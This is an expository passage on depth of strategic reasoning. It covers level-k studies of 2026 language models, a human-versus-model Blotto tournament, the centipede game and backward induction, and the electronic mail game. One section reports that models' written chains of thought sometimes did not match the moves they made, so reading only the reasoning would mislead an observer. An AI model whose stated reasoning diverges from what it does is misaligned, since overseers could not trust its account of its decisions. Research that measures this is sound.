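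The other two games are an auction in which both bidders pay, and a demand game in which two players ask for shares of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player who asked for less still gets 80 percent of what they asked for.

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The opponents were at levels 0 to 9, so the correct reply was at levels 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could only look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the lowest and highest share of correct replies among the four models:

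| Game | Opponent's level stated | Level inferred from 30 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Altered money request | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which both pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the prompt stated the level, three of the models were right at least 71 percent of the time in every game, at depths that earlier studies hadn't tested. Remembering published solutions can't explain this. Sonnet had the lowest score in every game, but at least 91 percent of its answers were within one level of the right one. It made its best replies correctly but stopped one step early when the target was above level 4. Above that level, the prompts also gave the opponent's level as a number instead of describing its sophistication in words, so Sonnet may have misinterpreted the number rather than reached the limit of how many steps it can reason.

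Inferring the level from past moves was far harder in the auction and the demand game, but no harder in the altered money-request game, where Sonnet improved from 49 to 81 percent. The way the data was made may partly explain this. Zhang and Sarkar generated the past moves with a form of the logit rule, so opponents sometimes made mistakes, and the same setting produces much more noise in some games than in others. By their formula, a level-1 opponent makes its best move about 96 percent of the time in the altered money-request game, where missing the bonus greatly reduces its payoff, but only about 41 percent of the time in the demand game, where asking for slightly too little barely reduces it.

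Noise can't be the whole explanation. In the demand game, the best move is still the opponent's most likely one, yet at most 6 percent of the models' answers were within one level of the right reply.

### Whether stated reasoning shows depth

Models usually write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text does not conclusively show how deeply a model reasons, because the model can recite steps it has seen in discussions of the game. In Alekseenko and colleagues' data, all but 23 of the 4,000 explanations contained strategic reasoning, and most went through more than one step. But GPT-4o mini's reasoning from 50 to 22 in the two-player game was as fluent as its reasoning in the larger games, even though it missed the point of the two-player game.

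The new games offer better evidence. Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each chain of thought without seeing the move that followed and extract what the player expected its opponent to do. When the prompt stated the opponent's level, the expectation and the move implied almost the same depth across the whole range from 1 to 10. Such agreement would be hard to produce by accident in an unfamiliar game. But it doesn't prove that the written reasoning caused the move, and Zhang and Sarkar say they measured only consistency. They cite earlier experiments in which models relied on information missing from their explanations.

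The models' moves also stopped matching their reasoning when they had to infer the opponent's level. Against the opponents that reasoned most deeply, they identified the level almost exactly and should have asked for 50 in the altered money-request game, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70, the level-0 move. Against level-0 opponents, they identified the level correctly but then went several steps past the best reply. Someone who read only the chain of thought would have concluded that the models answered correctly.

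Each model was more accurate in the trials where it wrote that the opponent was thinking about its own choice. Sonnet, for example, was 40 percent accurate in those trials and 19 percent accurate in the rest. Zhang and Sarkar also say that the models that do this more often perform better, but their figures don't support this. Sonnet did it in only 6 percent of trials and was the most accurate overall, while DeepSeek did it in 66 percent.

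### A tournament that people won

In the Colonel Blotto game, two players divide resources between several battlefields. Unlike the guessing game, where a player can aim for one number, it has no such target, because any fixed division loses to some other division. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran the game as an election in which each candidate spreads 100 campaign trips over nine states. A candidate wins every state it visits more often than its rival, and the candidate with more states wins the match.

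Three tournaments used strategies that people submitted in October and November 2025. The last one matched 207 human strategies with 207 from 26 language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every strategy played every other once. People took the top ten places, as they had when only a few models took part. The human strategies won an average of 4.63 states per match, and the models' strategies won 4.37.

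The title is a little harsh on the best models. A strategy could earn at most 413 points, one for each match. The scores for each model imply that the human strategies averaged about 238 points and the models' strategies about 175. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291 and GPT-5 277, all well above the human average. Weak models, such as Llama 3.1 8B at 67, pulled the models' average down. But no model strategy reached the 340 points required for tenth place.

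In this game, players who reason more steps ahead give up more states to strengthen the others. A level 0 player makes about 11 trips to every state. A level 1 player abandons one state and outbids level 0 players in the other eight, and players at each further level abandon one more. A level 4 player concentrates on five states, just enough for a majority. People who did this scored 34 to 44 points more than those at level 0, depending on the tournament. Levels 1 to 3 brought no reliable gain, and going beyond level 4 helped only a little in the first tournament and not at all in the last.

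Nearly half of the human strategies in the last tournament were at level 4, compared with 19 percent of the models' strategies. The level-0 group included 27 percent of the models' strategies and 7 percent of the human ones. The models also favoured certain numbers, a habit that is easy to exploit. About 43 percent of their allocations to individual states ended in the digit 1, probably because dividing 100 trips evenly among nine states gives about 11 each.

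Participants could submit a different strategy for each tournament, but most changed little when models joined, so the human advantage didn't come from adapting to machines. Dagaev and colleagues infer that people treated the models much like human rivals, unlike Barak and Costa-Gomes's participants in the guessing game. Adapting may be easier in that game because it only means choosing a smaller number.

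### Limits like people's, or limits of another kind

Many models' guesses against people correspond to levels 1 to 3. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that this resemblance to human play is superficial and that models do not have the same limited rationality as the people whose writing they learned from. People fall short of the textbook solution because their memory and attention are limited. A language model can retrieve the solution to a well-known game from its training text, and in an unfamiliar game it is limited by the computation it may use, the length of text it can handle and the patterns it has learned.

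The theory makes different predictions for language models than for people. It predicts that a model's errors will change with how much computation it can use and how the prompt is worded, but not with how the opponent is described, and that the model won't adjust over repeated rounds as people do.

A month later, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reported experiments that partly support this. The experiments tested one model family, Qwen 2.5 from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, under 360 combinations of settings. In a ten-round game, four players each decided how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot, and every token returned 0.4 to each player. A selfish player contributes nothing. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then contribute 0.91 fewer each round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at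 every size. Even when the prompt announced the last round, the largest model kept contributing at all but one of the randomness settings.

Teo concludes that models retrieve a level of reasoning for each type of game and keep to it, and that larger models retrieve a deeper level. The guessing-game results cast doubt on the link between size and depth. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 44.44 at every setting. This is 100 · (2/3)², the highest guess left after two rounds of deletion, so the model may have started at 100 and multiplied by 2/3 twice. Measured from 50, the same answer is less than one level deep. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.9 when Teo stored each parameter in four bits and 44.5 with eight bits. The four-bit version is unlikely to have reasoned far more deeply than the more precise one.

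Newer models don't all play in this static way. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, across 38 games and 51,906 trials. In ten-round games of cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 and never in round 10, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. It may have failed to look ahead, or it may value cooperation for its own sake, and Affonso notes that the design can't separate the two explanations. The strongest models played each fixed opponent only once per game, so their individual figures are imprecise.

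Affonso's scores for strategic depth vary much less than the cooperation rates, ranging from 0.54 to 0.90 while cooperation ranges from 1.5 to 71.5 percent. The depth scores show no clear pattern by developer. Each score combines results from two guessing games, a money-request game and two centipede games, in which players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot. The combined score can't show whether a model that does well in the guessing games also reasons backward from the end of a centipede game.

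Cooperation rates also changed between model generations, falling from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, and rising from 8.3 to 56.8 percent among Google's Flash models. Results for one model therefore don't reliably predict how its successor will play.

The evidence supports the prediction about opponents least. Kim's models moved from 20 to 0 when their opponents changed from humans to AIs, and Gemini moved from 25 to almost 0 when its opponents became more reflective. Teo could reply that these are sensible responses rather than errors, because the theory counts level-k play as correct where equilibrium is implausible. But if what counts as correct can change with the game, the theory rules out much less.

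The evidence on wording, such as GPT-4o mini's jump from 22 to 33, fits the theory better, though none of these studies tried the same rewordings on people. The depth of reasoning also suggests a difference in kind between models and people. According to Zhang and Sarkar, experiments with comparable games look for at most about four levels in people, while the models they tested often replied correctly at twice that depth when the prompt stated the opponent's level. The same models did badly in two of the four games when they had to infer the level from 30 noisy moves. Zhang and Sarkar did not test people, so it is unclear whether people would infer the level any better.

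## The centipede game and reasoning back from the end

In the guessing game, everyone chooses once, at the same time. When players take turns, each one also sees the other's earlier moves and has to decide what those moves reveal. Robert Rosenthal devised the centipede game in 1981 to show how strange backward induction can look in such games. The name comes from a later version with 100 moves.

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had people play a four-move version. The game starts with two piles of money, one four times as large as the other. Ann moves first. She can take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves Bob the smaller one, or pass. A pass doubles both piles and gives the other player the same choice.

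| Game ends when | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

At move 4 Bob prefers $3.20 to $1.60, so he takes. At move 3 Ann foresees this and prefers $1.60 to $0.80, so she takes. At move 2 Bob prefers $0.80 to the $0.40 he would get if Ann took next, so he takes. Ann therefore takes at move 1, and the players get 50 cents between them, though both would have done far better if nobody had taken. Ann also takes at move 1 in every Nash equilibrium of the game.

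This result depends on each player being confident that the other will take at the next move. Suppose Ann passes at move 1 and plans to take at move 3. She gets $1.60 if Bob passes in between and $0.20 if he doesn't. If he passes with probability q, she gets $0.20 + $1.40q on average, which is more than the $0.40 she would get by taking at move 1 if q is above 1/7, or about 14 percent. Because the piles double each time, the same threshold applies at moves 2 and 3. A selfish player who understands the game perfectly should therefore pass at any of these moves if she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other player will pass next.

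### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that players reach the backward-induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge at the start of the game. The theorem applies to games in which players move in turn, see every earlier move, and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

The proof uses a set of possible states of the world. In each state, every player has a complete strategy, which specifies a move for each of her turns, including those the game never reaches. A player knows her own strategy but may be unsure of the others'. She counts as rational if, at each of her turns, there is no other strategy that she knows would give her a higher payoff from that turn on.

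Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, present the argument as an induction from the last move. At move 4, Bob knows that taking gives him more, so if he is rational, his strategy is to take there. Ann knows that Bob is rational, so she knows his strategy for move 4 and, being rational herself, takes at move 3. Bob knows all of that, so he takes at move 2, and by the same reasoning Ann takes at move 1. As with the cuts in the guessing game, each step back uses one more layer of knowledge. A game of four moves needs only three layers, and the third is that Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows he is rational.

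### What to think after an unexpected pass

The induction relies on what Bob would do at move 2, yet it concludes that he never gets to move. If he does get to move, Ann has passed, but what the induction assumes he knows implies that she would take. Bob therefore can't know both that rationality is common knowledge and that Ann has passed, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny. Bicchieri set out the difficulty in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (1988), and Ken Binmore raised a similar objection.

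After Ann passes at move 1, Bob has to give up some belief, and the game doesn't determine which. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, list two possibilities for a three-move version. Ann may have made a mistake, or she may doubt that Bob is both rational and expecting her to take later. If Bob thinks her pass was a slip that she won't repeat, he should take. But if he thinks there is more than a 1/7 chance that she will pass again, he should pass too. If Ann foresaw that he would pass for this reason, her own pass was rational.

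In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1995) argued that rationality cannot be common belief throughout every possible play of a game. Because this common belief can break down during play, even players who start with it can rationally depart from backward induction.

Robert Stalnaker turned the objection into a formal counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a three-move game designed by Joseph Halpern. Ann can stop, which gives both players 2, or continue. Bob can then stop, which gives both 1, or continue. If both continue, Ann can then stop, which gives both 0, or continue, which gives both 3. The players want the same thing, and under backward induction both continue to the end.

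Suppose that Ann plans to stop at once but would continue if she ever got the last move, that Bob would stop if he got to move, and that all of this is common knowledge. Ann is rational, because continuing would get her 1 instead of 2. Bob's plan can be rational too, even though he knows that Ann would continue at the end, because Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would believe if he actually had to move. Ann would have done something he had ruled out, so he might think it possible that she would stop at the end and leave them with 0. Taking a sure 1 would then not be irrational. By Stalnaker's definition both players are rational and this is common knowledge, yet they get 2 each instead of 3.

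Halpern showed in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2016, first published in 2001) that Aumann and Stalnaker were both right under their own definitions. Aumann judges Bob's move by what Bob knows at the start of the game, and Stalnaker by what Bob would believe after the surprise. Halpern also showed that backward induction holds under Stalnaker's definition if, after a surprise, players consider possible only the continuations they considered possible before it. In the example, Bob would have to stay certain that Ann will continue at the end, even though she has just proved him wrong about her first move.

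That is reasonable if Bob thinks the surprising move was a mistake, and much less so if he takes it as evidence about how Ann thinks. In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter (1997) reached a related result within Aumann's framework, showing that backward induction requires players to know that later movers will be rational, but doesn't require them to believe that earlier moves were rational.

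Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls the objection unsound and avoids it with a proof that doesn't depend on what anyone would do at a turn that doesn't come. Suppose move 3 is the latest move the players could reach while it is common knowledge that they choose rationally whenever they do move. Then Bob passed at move 2 knowing that the game would go no further than move 3, so he knew that Ann would take next. He would have done better to take, which contradicts his rationality. The same argument rules out moves 2 and 4 as the latest, which leaves only move 1.

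This settles the matter for the centipede game, though Aumann notes that the shortcut doesn't work for games in general. The argument also requires "knowledge" to mean absolute certainty, and Aumann says that belief with probability 1 isn't enough. What a player knows can't turn out to be false, so under common knowledge of rationality the surprising pass never happens. Reny's players have beliefs, which can be wrong. A forecaster who applies the theorem to real players, human or artificial, has to assume that none of them could be mistaken about the others, which the theorem doesn't justify.

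### What a small doubt can do

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson asked what happens when players are almost sure they face a rational egoist. By backward induction, two egoists who play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times should defect in every round. They will defect in the last round whatever happened before, so cooperating in the second-to-last round brings no later reward, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

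Suppose Ann thinks there is a small probability ε that Bob plays tit-for-tat, which means that he cooperates in the first round and then copies her previous move. The payoffs are as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 4 and 0 if only one defects). If Ann always defects for n rounds, she gets n + 3 from tit-for-tat and n from a Bob who always defects. Her average is n + 3ε. If she instead cooperates until Bob defects and then defects for good, she gets 3n from tit-for-tat and n − 1 from the defector, for an average of

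3nε + (n − 1)(1 − ε) = n + 2nε − 1 + ε.

This plan is better when n is greater than 1 + 1/(2ε), or more than 51 rounds if ε is 1 percent. She can lose at most one point, while her possible gain grows with every round.

An egoistic Bob can exploit this. If he defects early, Ann learns that he is an egoist, and they both defect for the rest of the game. If he copies tit-for-tat, he gets 3 per round until close to the end. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on ε but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, two egoists therefore cooperate in almost every round, because one of them can't be sure that the other is an egoist.

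However, a forecaster who allows for a little irrationality also has to say what form it takes, because the outcome depends on it. If Ann suspected that Bob might cooperate unconditionally, she would have no reason to cooperate, because defecting against such a player is always better. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed that modellers who are free to choose the unusual type can justify almost any outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure alone.

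McKelvey and Palfrey applied the idea to the centipede game, with altruists who always pass. Let a be the share of altruists. A selfish Bob takes at move 4, so a selfish Ann is willing to pass at move 3 only if she thinks there is at least a 1/7 chance that he is an altruist. That gives a selfish Bob a reason to pass at move 2 and be mistaken for one. But if he always passed, Ann would learn nothing from it. For small a, he passes in equilibrium just often enough that, after a pass, she puts the chance that he is an altruist at 1/7. This makes the overall probability that Bob passes, whether selfish or altruistic, 7a. At move 1, Ann should pass if 7a is more than 1/7, so the prediction is overturned once a exceeds 1/49, or about 2 percent. With six moves instead of four, the threshold falls to 1/343.

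### How people play

McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects were students who met a new partner in each game. In the 281 four-move games at the stakes in the table, 7 percent ended at move 1, 36 percent at move 2, 37 percent at move 3 and 15 percent at move 4. In the remaining 5 percent, the players passed at every move. The first player took immediately in only 37 of all 662 games, which include longer games and games with higher stakes.

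Passing was also profitable. Bob passed at move 2 in about 62 percent of the games that reached it. Ann would have averaged about $1.06 by passing at move 1 and taking at move 3, compared with $0.40 for taking at once, so a player with perfect foresight about these opponents would not have followed backward induction.

Poor foresight can't explain all of the passing. At move 4 nothing remains to foresee, yet 14 of the 57 players who got there passed and gave up half their money. They may have been generous or made mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that about 5 percent of players were altruists, but altruists alone don't account for the data. With a at 5 percent, the simple model above predicts that Bob takes in 65 percent of the games that reach move 2, but he did so in only 38 percent. Their fitted model therefore also includes errors. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey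 and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the experiment and found that play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster.

If people pass because they can't reason backward, expert chess players should pass less. *Field Centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009) reports an experiment with players recruited at chess tournaments, in which 69 percent of them took at the first move, including every Grandmaster who moved first. In a separate laboratory experiment, students took at the first move in 3 percent of games against other students and in about 30 percent against chess players. The difference came from who the students were playing, not from any improvement in their backward induction. Chess players likewise took at the first move about half as often against students as against each other.

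Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), in *Checkmate*, found nearly the opposite. Their chess players almost never took at the first move, and none of the 16 Grandmasters did. The same players also played a game that tests backward reasoning without requiring them to predict their opponent. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 89 can force a win, as can one who brings it to 78, 67 and so on down to 1. Many of the chess players worked this out, but those who did were no more likely to take early in the centipede game.

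The two studies disagree about chess players, and neither shows that players pass because they can't reason backward. Grandmasters should pass if they expect other Grandmasters to pass, and take otherwise. Different expectations could therefore explain the difference between the samples, although neither experiment establishes that they do.

In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people played six centipede games both move by move and by committing in advance to the turn at which they would take. Standard theory treats the two procedures as equivalent, but games lasted longer when players committed in advance. A cognitive hierarchy model predicts this difference. In a four-move game played move by move, a level-0 player chooses at random and so takes at her first turn with probability 1/2. When she commits in advance, she picks at random among three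 plans (take at the first turn, take at the second, never take), so the probability falls to 1/3. More sophisticated players expect this extra passing and so pass for longer themselves. The best-fitting model combined this hierarchy with noisy choices.

### Players who see only part of the game

Players may also pass because they look only a few moves ahead. To apply this explanation to the four-move game, we need a rule for how a player values what lies beyond her horizon. Suppose she takes the plain average of all the outcomes that could still follow, works backward from that value, and repeats the calculation at her next turn.

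Let both players see two moves, their own and the next. At move 2, Bob looks as far as Ann's choice at move 3. If she passes, the remaining outcomes give her $0.80 or $6.40, an average of $3.60, so he expects her to pass up the $1.60. His own average would then be $2.40, so he passes. Similar reasoning makes Ann pass at move 1. At move 3, however, she can see the end of the game. She realises that Bob will take next, and takes first. Other horizons work the same way:

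| Moves each player sees | Game ends at | Share of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move 4 | 15% |
| 2 | Move 3 | 37% |
| 3 | Move 2 | 36% |
| 4 | Move 1 | 7% |

Each additional move that the players look ahead ends the game one move earlier and lowers their combined payoff. The last column doesn't show how far ahead people actually look, because altruism, errors and beliefs about the opponent can produce the same endings.

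Philippe Jehiel's *Limited Horizon Forecast in Repeated Alternate Games* (1995) presents a different kind of limited-foresight model. Its players forecast only a fixed number of coming moves, but their forecasts are correct, as they might be after long experience. Jehiel studied games without a last move. In the four-move centipede game, correct forecasts would make the players take at once, even if each player forecast only the other's next move and nobody thought through the whole chain. Ann expects Bob to take at move 4, so she takes at move 3. Bob expects that, so he takes at move 2. Ann expects that in turn, so she takes at move 1.

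A short horizon therefore explains passing in this game only if the players also predict wrongly. In the table's second row, Bob passes at move 2 because he expects Ann to pass at move 3, but she takes.

In Jeevant Rampal's *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (2022), players have different horizons and are unsure how far their opponents can see. Players see further into the game as it proceeds, so someone who passed early may notice the danger later. Under the averaging rule above, a far-sighted Ann should pass at move 1 if she thinks there is more than a 1/7 chance that Bob sees only one or two moves. An observer who saw her pass might wrongly conclude that she was short-sighted.

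### Language models in the centipede game

In October 2026, Saponara, Abels and colleagues tested eight language models on a six-move version of the centipede game in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass, and whoever takes gets three-quarters of it. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in one variant and split the pot evenly in the other. Under backward induction, the first player should take at once in both variants. The researchers compared the models with 326 people, about half in each variant.

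They tested only models whose reasoning mode they could switch off, none of which were among the strongest available by then. At each move, they recorded the probability that the first word of the model's answer would be "take". The results therefore show the models' immediate responses, not what the models would conclude after working through the game.

GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B took with near certainty at most moves, as backward induction recommends. But GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen 3.5 9B passed a test on the rules less than 23 percent of the time. Taking yields the larger share of the pot immediately, so a model that simply picks the larger immediate payoff will make the same moves as one that reasons backward perfectly.

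GPT-5.1 always passed in the variant with the even split, even at the last move, where taking would have paid more, so poor foresight can't explain that last pass. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took from the third move on. Most models barely changed their play when the ending changed, while people cooperated more when a fair split was possible.

Saponara and colleagues then gave the models records of how individual participants had divided points between themselves and a stranger, and told the models to act on the preferences those records showed. The more generous the record, the less the models took, except at the last move of the variant that ends with nothing, where taking is better for both players. When the models' choices were weighted by how common each record was among the participants, they came closer to human play, on average by 25 percent in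 the variant that ends with nothing and 36 percent in the other. In the variant that ends with nothing, a player who flipped a coin at every move would still have played more like people than six of the eight models did.

The models' own preferences were harder to determine. When Saponara and colleagues gave them the same division task without any record to follow, the answers changed with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. On average, those answers didn't predict how a model played the centipede game.

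## The electronic mail game and almost-common knowledge

In the centipede game, both players know all the payoffs but may be unsure how the other reasons. In the electronic mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1989, the players have no doubt about each other's rationality, but their payoffs depend on a fact that only one of them learns directly. The other learns it through messages that occasionally get lost.

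### The coordinated attack problem

The electronic mail game resembles a problem in computer science, where machines on an unreliable network often have to act together. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses illustrated the problem, in work best known from a 1990 article, with a story about two generals on hills overlooking an enemy. In the version in Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996), the generals win if both attack an unprepared enemy at dawn, and lose if only one attacks. Only the first general knows whether the enemy is unprepared. The generals communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

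If every messenger may go missing, no plan lets the generals sometimes attack together and never attack alone. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough, and take the smallest. It can't be zero, because the second general has to hear that the enemy is unprepared. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so that general must attack either way. To avoid a lone attack, the other general must then attack even if the message didn't arrive. One message fewer would therefore have been enough, which is a contradiction.

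This demand is too strict for most purposes. Suppose the first general has orders to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second has orders to attack on receiving one message. If one messenger in a hundred goes missing, they attack together 99 percent of the time when the enemy is unprepared. Morris and Shin argue that computers following a protocol can easily achieve this kind of success. It is harder for generals who decide for themselves once they know which messages have come back, like the players in Rubinstein's game.

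### Why the players never attack

Let Ann and Bob be the generals. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, gives each of them these payoffs:

| | Enemy strong | Enemy weak |
|---|---|---|
| Attack together | −2 | 1 |
| Attack alone | −2 | −2 |
| Don't attack | 0 | 0 |

The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only Ann finds out which. If it is weak, her computer automatically sends Bob's a message. Bob's computer confirms, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer sent, and decides. Each message has probability ε of getting lost, so if ε is 1 percent and the enemy is weak, 99 messages arrive on average.

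If it were common knowledge that the enemy is weak, attacking together would be an equilibrium. With the messages, the players reason upwards from the lowest count:

- Ann's computer sent nothing. The enemy is strong, so she doesn't attack.
- Bob's computer sent nothing. Either the enemy is strong or Ann's first message got lost. Bob is 99 percent sure that the enemy is strong, so he doesn't attack.
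- Ann's computer sent one message and got no reply. Either her message got lost or Bob's confirmation did. Her message had the first chance to go missing, so it is slightly the likelier, with probability 1/(2 − ε), or 50.3 percent. In that case Bob doesn't attack. Even if he attacks in the other case, attacking is worth at most 0.497 − 2 × 0.503 = −0.51 to her, so she doesn't attack.
- Bob's computer sent one message and got no reply. Either his confirmation got lost or Ann's answer to it did, with the same odds. In the likelier case Ann has sent only one message and won't attack, so he doesn't either.

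The last step repeats for every higher message count. Making the network more reliable doesn't help, because the exchange ends only when a message is lost, and neither player can tell whether it was their own last message or the other's reply to it.

Morris and Shin point out that the argument works no matter how unlikely the enemy is to be strong, as long as a message is even less likely to get lost. If the enemy is strong 2 percent of the time, ε is 1 percent, and Bob has heard nothing, he thinks there is about a 67 percent chance that the enemy is strong. He therefore stays put, and the rest of the argument follows as before.

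Like the deletions in earlier games, the induction requires common knowledge of rationality and a lot of reasoning, but not correct predictions. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls the result a sharp discontinuity, because attacking together is an equilibrium under common knowledge but not under any finite number of levels of knowledge. Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave this way. In a passage that Strzalecki quotes, he grouped the game with the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and the centipede game, and suggested that "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning".

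### The stag hunt and risk dominance

Against a weak enemy, the generals are playing a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Say that a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and a failed stag hunt 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who thinks the other will go for the stag with probability q expects 4q from joining in, so joining is better only if q is above 3/4. (Some models of conflict between humans and AIs have the same structure.)

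John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between such equilibria. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to take either action. Hunting stag has an expected payoff of 2 and hunting hare 3, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, although both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium. If a hare were worth only 1, the stag equilibrium would be risk-dominant. For the generals, attacking at even odds has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so not attacking is risk-dominant.

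Rubinstein's induction never stops because at each step a player is about half sure that the other will hold back, and at those odds holding back is the better choice. If a failed attack had a payoff of −0.5 instead of −2, attacking at even odds would have an expected payoff of 0.25. The induction would then stop at Ann's first message, and the generals could attack together.

Automatic confirmations of confirmations are a contrived source of doubt, but small errors in estimating payoffs have the same effect. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies two-player, two-action games in which each player observes the payoffs with some noise. It shows that as the noise vanishes, repeatedly deleting dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

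An investment game illustrates the mechanism. Investing pays each player θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, and staying out pays 0. Neither player should invest if θ is below 0, and both should if it is above 1. If θ is between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, both investing and both staying out are equilibria. In a modified version of the game, each player sees only an estimate of θ with a tiny error, and all values of θ are about equally likely beforehand.

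A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out. A player whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks there is an even chance that the other's estimate is lower. The other player would then stay out, so investing is worth at most about −0.5. Someone with a slightly higher estimate therefore stays out too, which raises the border below which players stay out. For a player at a border of k, investing is worth at most about k − 0.5, so the border keeps rising until it reaches 0.5. By the same argument, working down from 1, everyone with an estimate above 0.5 invests. The risk-dominance test gives the same cutoff, as does an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. Two players who both estimate θ at 0.4 therefore stay out, even though they are sure that investing together would benefit them both.

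The deletions can only start if values of θ below 0 and above 1 are possible, even if the true value is far from them. Players must also have no other information about what their opponent has seen. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) considers a general who can see that the messenger has crossed the first valley. The generals must then also coordinate on how to interpret this extra information.

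### Belief that stays high at every level

Ten confirmed messages seem to bring the players close to common knowledge, because each is certain of the fact, certain that the other is certain, and so on for many levels. At the next level, though, confidence drops to about a half. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, studied a different approximation, which doesn't require certainty but sets a minimum confidence, p, for every level. A fact is common p-belief if each player assigns it probability at least p, assigns probability at least p to the others doing so, and so on without end.

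Common p-belief with a high enough p is sufficient for coordination when each player has finitely many actions. If an equilibrium is strict under common knowledge, meaning that each player would lose by deviating alone, it remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are common p-belief for some p below 1. Ann and Bob need p = 2/3, because attacking is worthwhile only if the other attacks with at least that probability.

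They can achieve this by switching off the confirmations. Suppose Ann's computer sends one message when the enemy is weak, and Bob's never replies. If the message arrives, Bob is certain that the enemy is weak, and Ann is 99 percent sure that he knows. Bob knows how sure she is, and no level of belief falls below 99 percent. Ann can therefore attack whenever the enemy is weak, for an average payoff of 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, and Bob can attack whenever he gets the message. With confirmations, Ann would not attack if she received no reply, which is why Morris and Shin call the system with endless confirmations foolish. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players in the same way.

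Coordination would also be easier if both generals lost 2 whenever only one attacked. Each would then want to attack once the other's chance of attacking exceeded 40 percent, so attacking would be risk-dominant. Morris and Shin show that joint attack is then possible under any system of messages if the enemy is rarely strong. If the enemy is strong 5 percent of the time, there is an equilibrium in which the generals attack together at least 85 percent of the time.

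Other communication problems are harder to prevent by design. According to *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000), the failure persists with more realistic message timing and with more than two players, and may persist when players choose whether to send messages. Morris and Shin also describe a case in which every message arrives, either immediately or a moment later. Suppose the generals have no synchronised clocks and lose heavily for every second that one of them fights alone. Each then wants to start no earlier than the other, so neither starts.

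Common p-belief can fail too when the players have a continuous range of choices. In Morris and Shin's example, two friends want to meet at a bar at one end of a street (point 0) if the weather is dry, and at a restaurant at the other end (point 1) if it is wet. Ann sees the weather, while Bob has a forecast that is right 99 percent of the time. Each wants to minimise the squared distance between them, so each picks a weighted average of the places where the other might be. If Bob follows his forecast to 0 or 1, Ann's best spots are 0.01 and 0.99, and his best replies are then about 0.02 and 0.98. Every round of reasoning shrinks the gap between the two spots by 2 percent, and in equilibrium the friends ignore the weather. Friends who stopped after three rounds would still choose spots within 3 percent of the street's length from the bar or the restaurant.

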